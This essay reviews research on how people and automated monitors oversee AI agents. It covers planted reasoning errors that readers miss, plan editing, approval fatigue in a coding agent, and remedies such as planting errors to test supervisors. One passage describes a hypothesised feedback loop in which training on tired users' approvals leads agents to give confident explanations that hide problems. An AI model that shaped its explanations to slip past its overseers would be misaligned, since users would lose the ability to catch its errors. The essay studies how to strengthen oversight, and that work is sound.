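Unlike exam problems, many moral questions have no answer that an expert can check, so readers have to rely more on the quality of the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour described was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. In some cases the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or text.

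Each person first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Error in the reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
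| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but they could notice a missing step only if they knew what should have been there. Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the ordinary reasoning of six models. For the supply vehicle, an explanation with a missing step would be "Driving on because the radar is clear". It is true but leaves out that the radar misses low obstacles, and only an operator who already knew this would object.

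Models that received the same texts were also much worse at finding missing steps than at finding contradictions or inventions. If an automated monitor reads an agent's traces, as some have proposed, it may therefore overlook the same errors as the operator.

Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who agreed with a verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that readers who like a conclusion do not examine the reasoning behind it. People could also have agreed with a verdict because they had found nothing wrong. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it shows that many people miss an error even when asked about it directly. Readers who do not expect an error would probably miss more.

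Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", made this worse. It reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40%, so about 38% of readers would report an error that half would have reported with neutral wording. Agreement and trust ratings hardly changed, so a designer would not have noticed the problem from either.

### Checking a plan and checking an action

An agent's explanation is often a plan that the user can approve or change before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people trust an agent appropriately. The 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action.

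Half the participants could edit the plan, and the other half had to accept it. Independently of this, half could approve, correct or replace each action, while for the other half the agent carried out the plan by itself. The agent's original plan had a flaw in three of the six tasks.

People trusted nearly all the plans. At least 90% of those who could not edit a flawed plan for booking a television repair said it would produce the right result. Averaged over all six tasks, each group judged the plans correctly 50% or 51% of the time. Someone who trusted every original plan would have scored 50%. Editing the plans did not make people better at judging them, and approving each action did not make them better at judging the results.

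Taking part did change how well some of the tasks turned out:

| Task | What people could change | Success if they could not | Success if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | The plan | 0% | 10–13% |
| Set an alarm (good plan) | The plan | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | Each action | 3–6% | 22–23% |

In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into a single step. The plan looked complete, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second exchange. To prevent this, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned plans into actions and then split the step, but most did not. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times.

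Editing also made some good plans worse, as can happen when people cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Experts in He and colleagues' study gave the original plans for the alarm, flight and travel tasks the top rating of 5, but after people edited the plans, the average ratings fell to between 4.3 and 4.8.

The trip failed for a different reason. The plan was good, but the agent then often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone approving each action could compare the two without knowing how the agent worked. This was the only task in which control over the actions significantly improved the result, but more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong.

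The plan was therefore an incomplete explanation of what the agent would do. About a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, so that users can see the effect of an edit. They also suggest letting the agent complete the task in a simulation first, so that the user can check the outcome and decide whether to step in.

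Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, which would make involving people in planning less useful and the remaining errors harder to spot. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Losing confidence would have been useful if they had lost more of it in the flawed plans, but their judgements did not improve.

### What people approve after the fiftieth request

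Users of coding agents may have to approve dozens of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure shows how well users choose, because approving 97% of requests could be right if fewer than 3% are dangerous, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

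Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent, and one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

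Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, in which an automated check, not the user, now reviews each action by default. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's comparison does not include how many safe commands the check and the testers would each have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. But the drop from 17% to 5% happened among people in that same setting, so low stakes are unlikely to explain it.

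According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's February 2026 study, reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

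On that reading, experience teaches people to stop checking every action and watch for signs of trouble, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The interruption rate also depends on how many actions a turn contains. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as newcomers' turns, 9% per turn is slightly fewer interruptions per action than the newcomers' 5%. Experience also doesn't necessarily improve judgement. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct.

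Anthropic also argued in February that its models could handle more independence than users gave them. According to The Decoder, part of the evidence was METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Such an agent can save a lot of work, but its user has to recognize the half of those tasks it got wrong.

### Explanations for people who cannot check the answer

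Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better explanations alone will not solve this problem, because reading them takes attention and skill, which long use of agents wears down. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and training therefore favours confident, simple explanations over those that expose a problem. Their paper reviews earlier research and proposes remedies without testing them.

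One of the remedies is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's, which would suit someone who can at least partly solve the problem, such as an experienced programmer. Someone who cannot solve it needs an explanation that turns the question into one they can answer. For example, a traveller who knows nothing about how an agent plans can see that an itinerary leaves out Nara, and a reader who cannot judge a moral argument can see that the picture contains no knife. For an agent that edits files, such an explanation might be a list of what it will delete, shown next to the user's original request. This would give the user much more to check than a fluent argument that the deletion is safe.

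When users can't check any part of the explanation in this way, giving them arguments on both sides is worth trying, especially if accepting a mistake would have serious consequences. This would probably work better if the argument against an action had to include either a specific problem or a statement that none was found. Arguments on both sides also take longer to read, so a user with 50 requests a day could not use them for every one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions so the user can review them together.

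They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisors notice. Anthropic's experiment did this once, with a single form of request. An organization could compare explanations the same way, by adding a trace to some requests and a two-sided argument to others and counting how many planted errors people catch with each. It would also need to count the good actions they reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff instead of improving the oversight.
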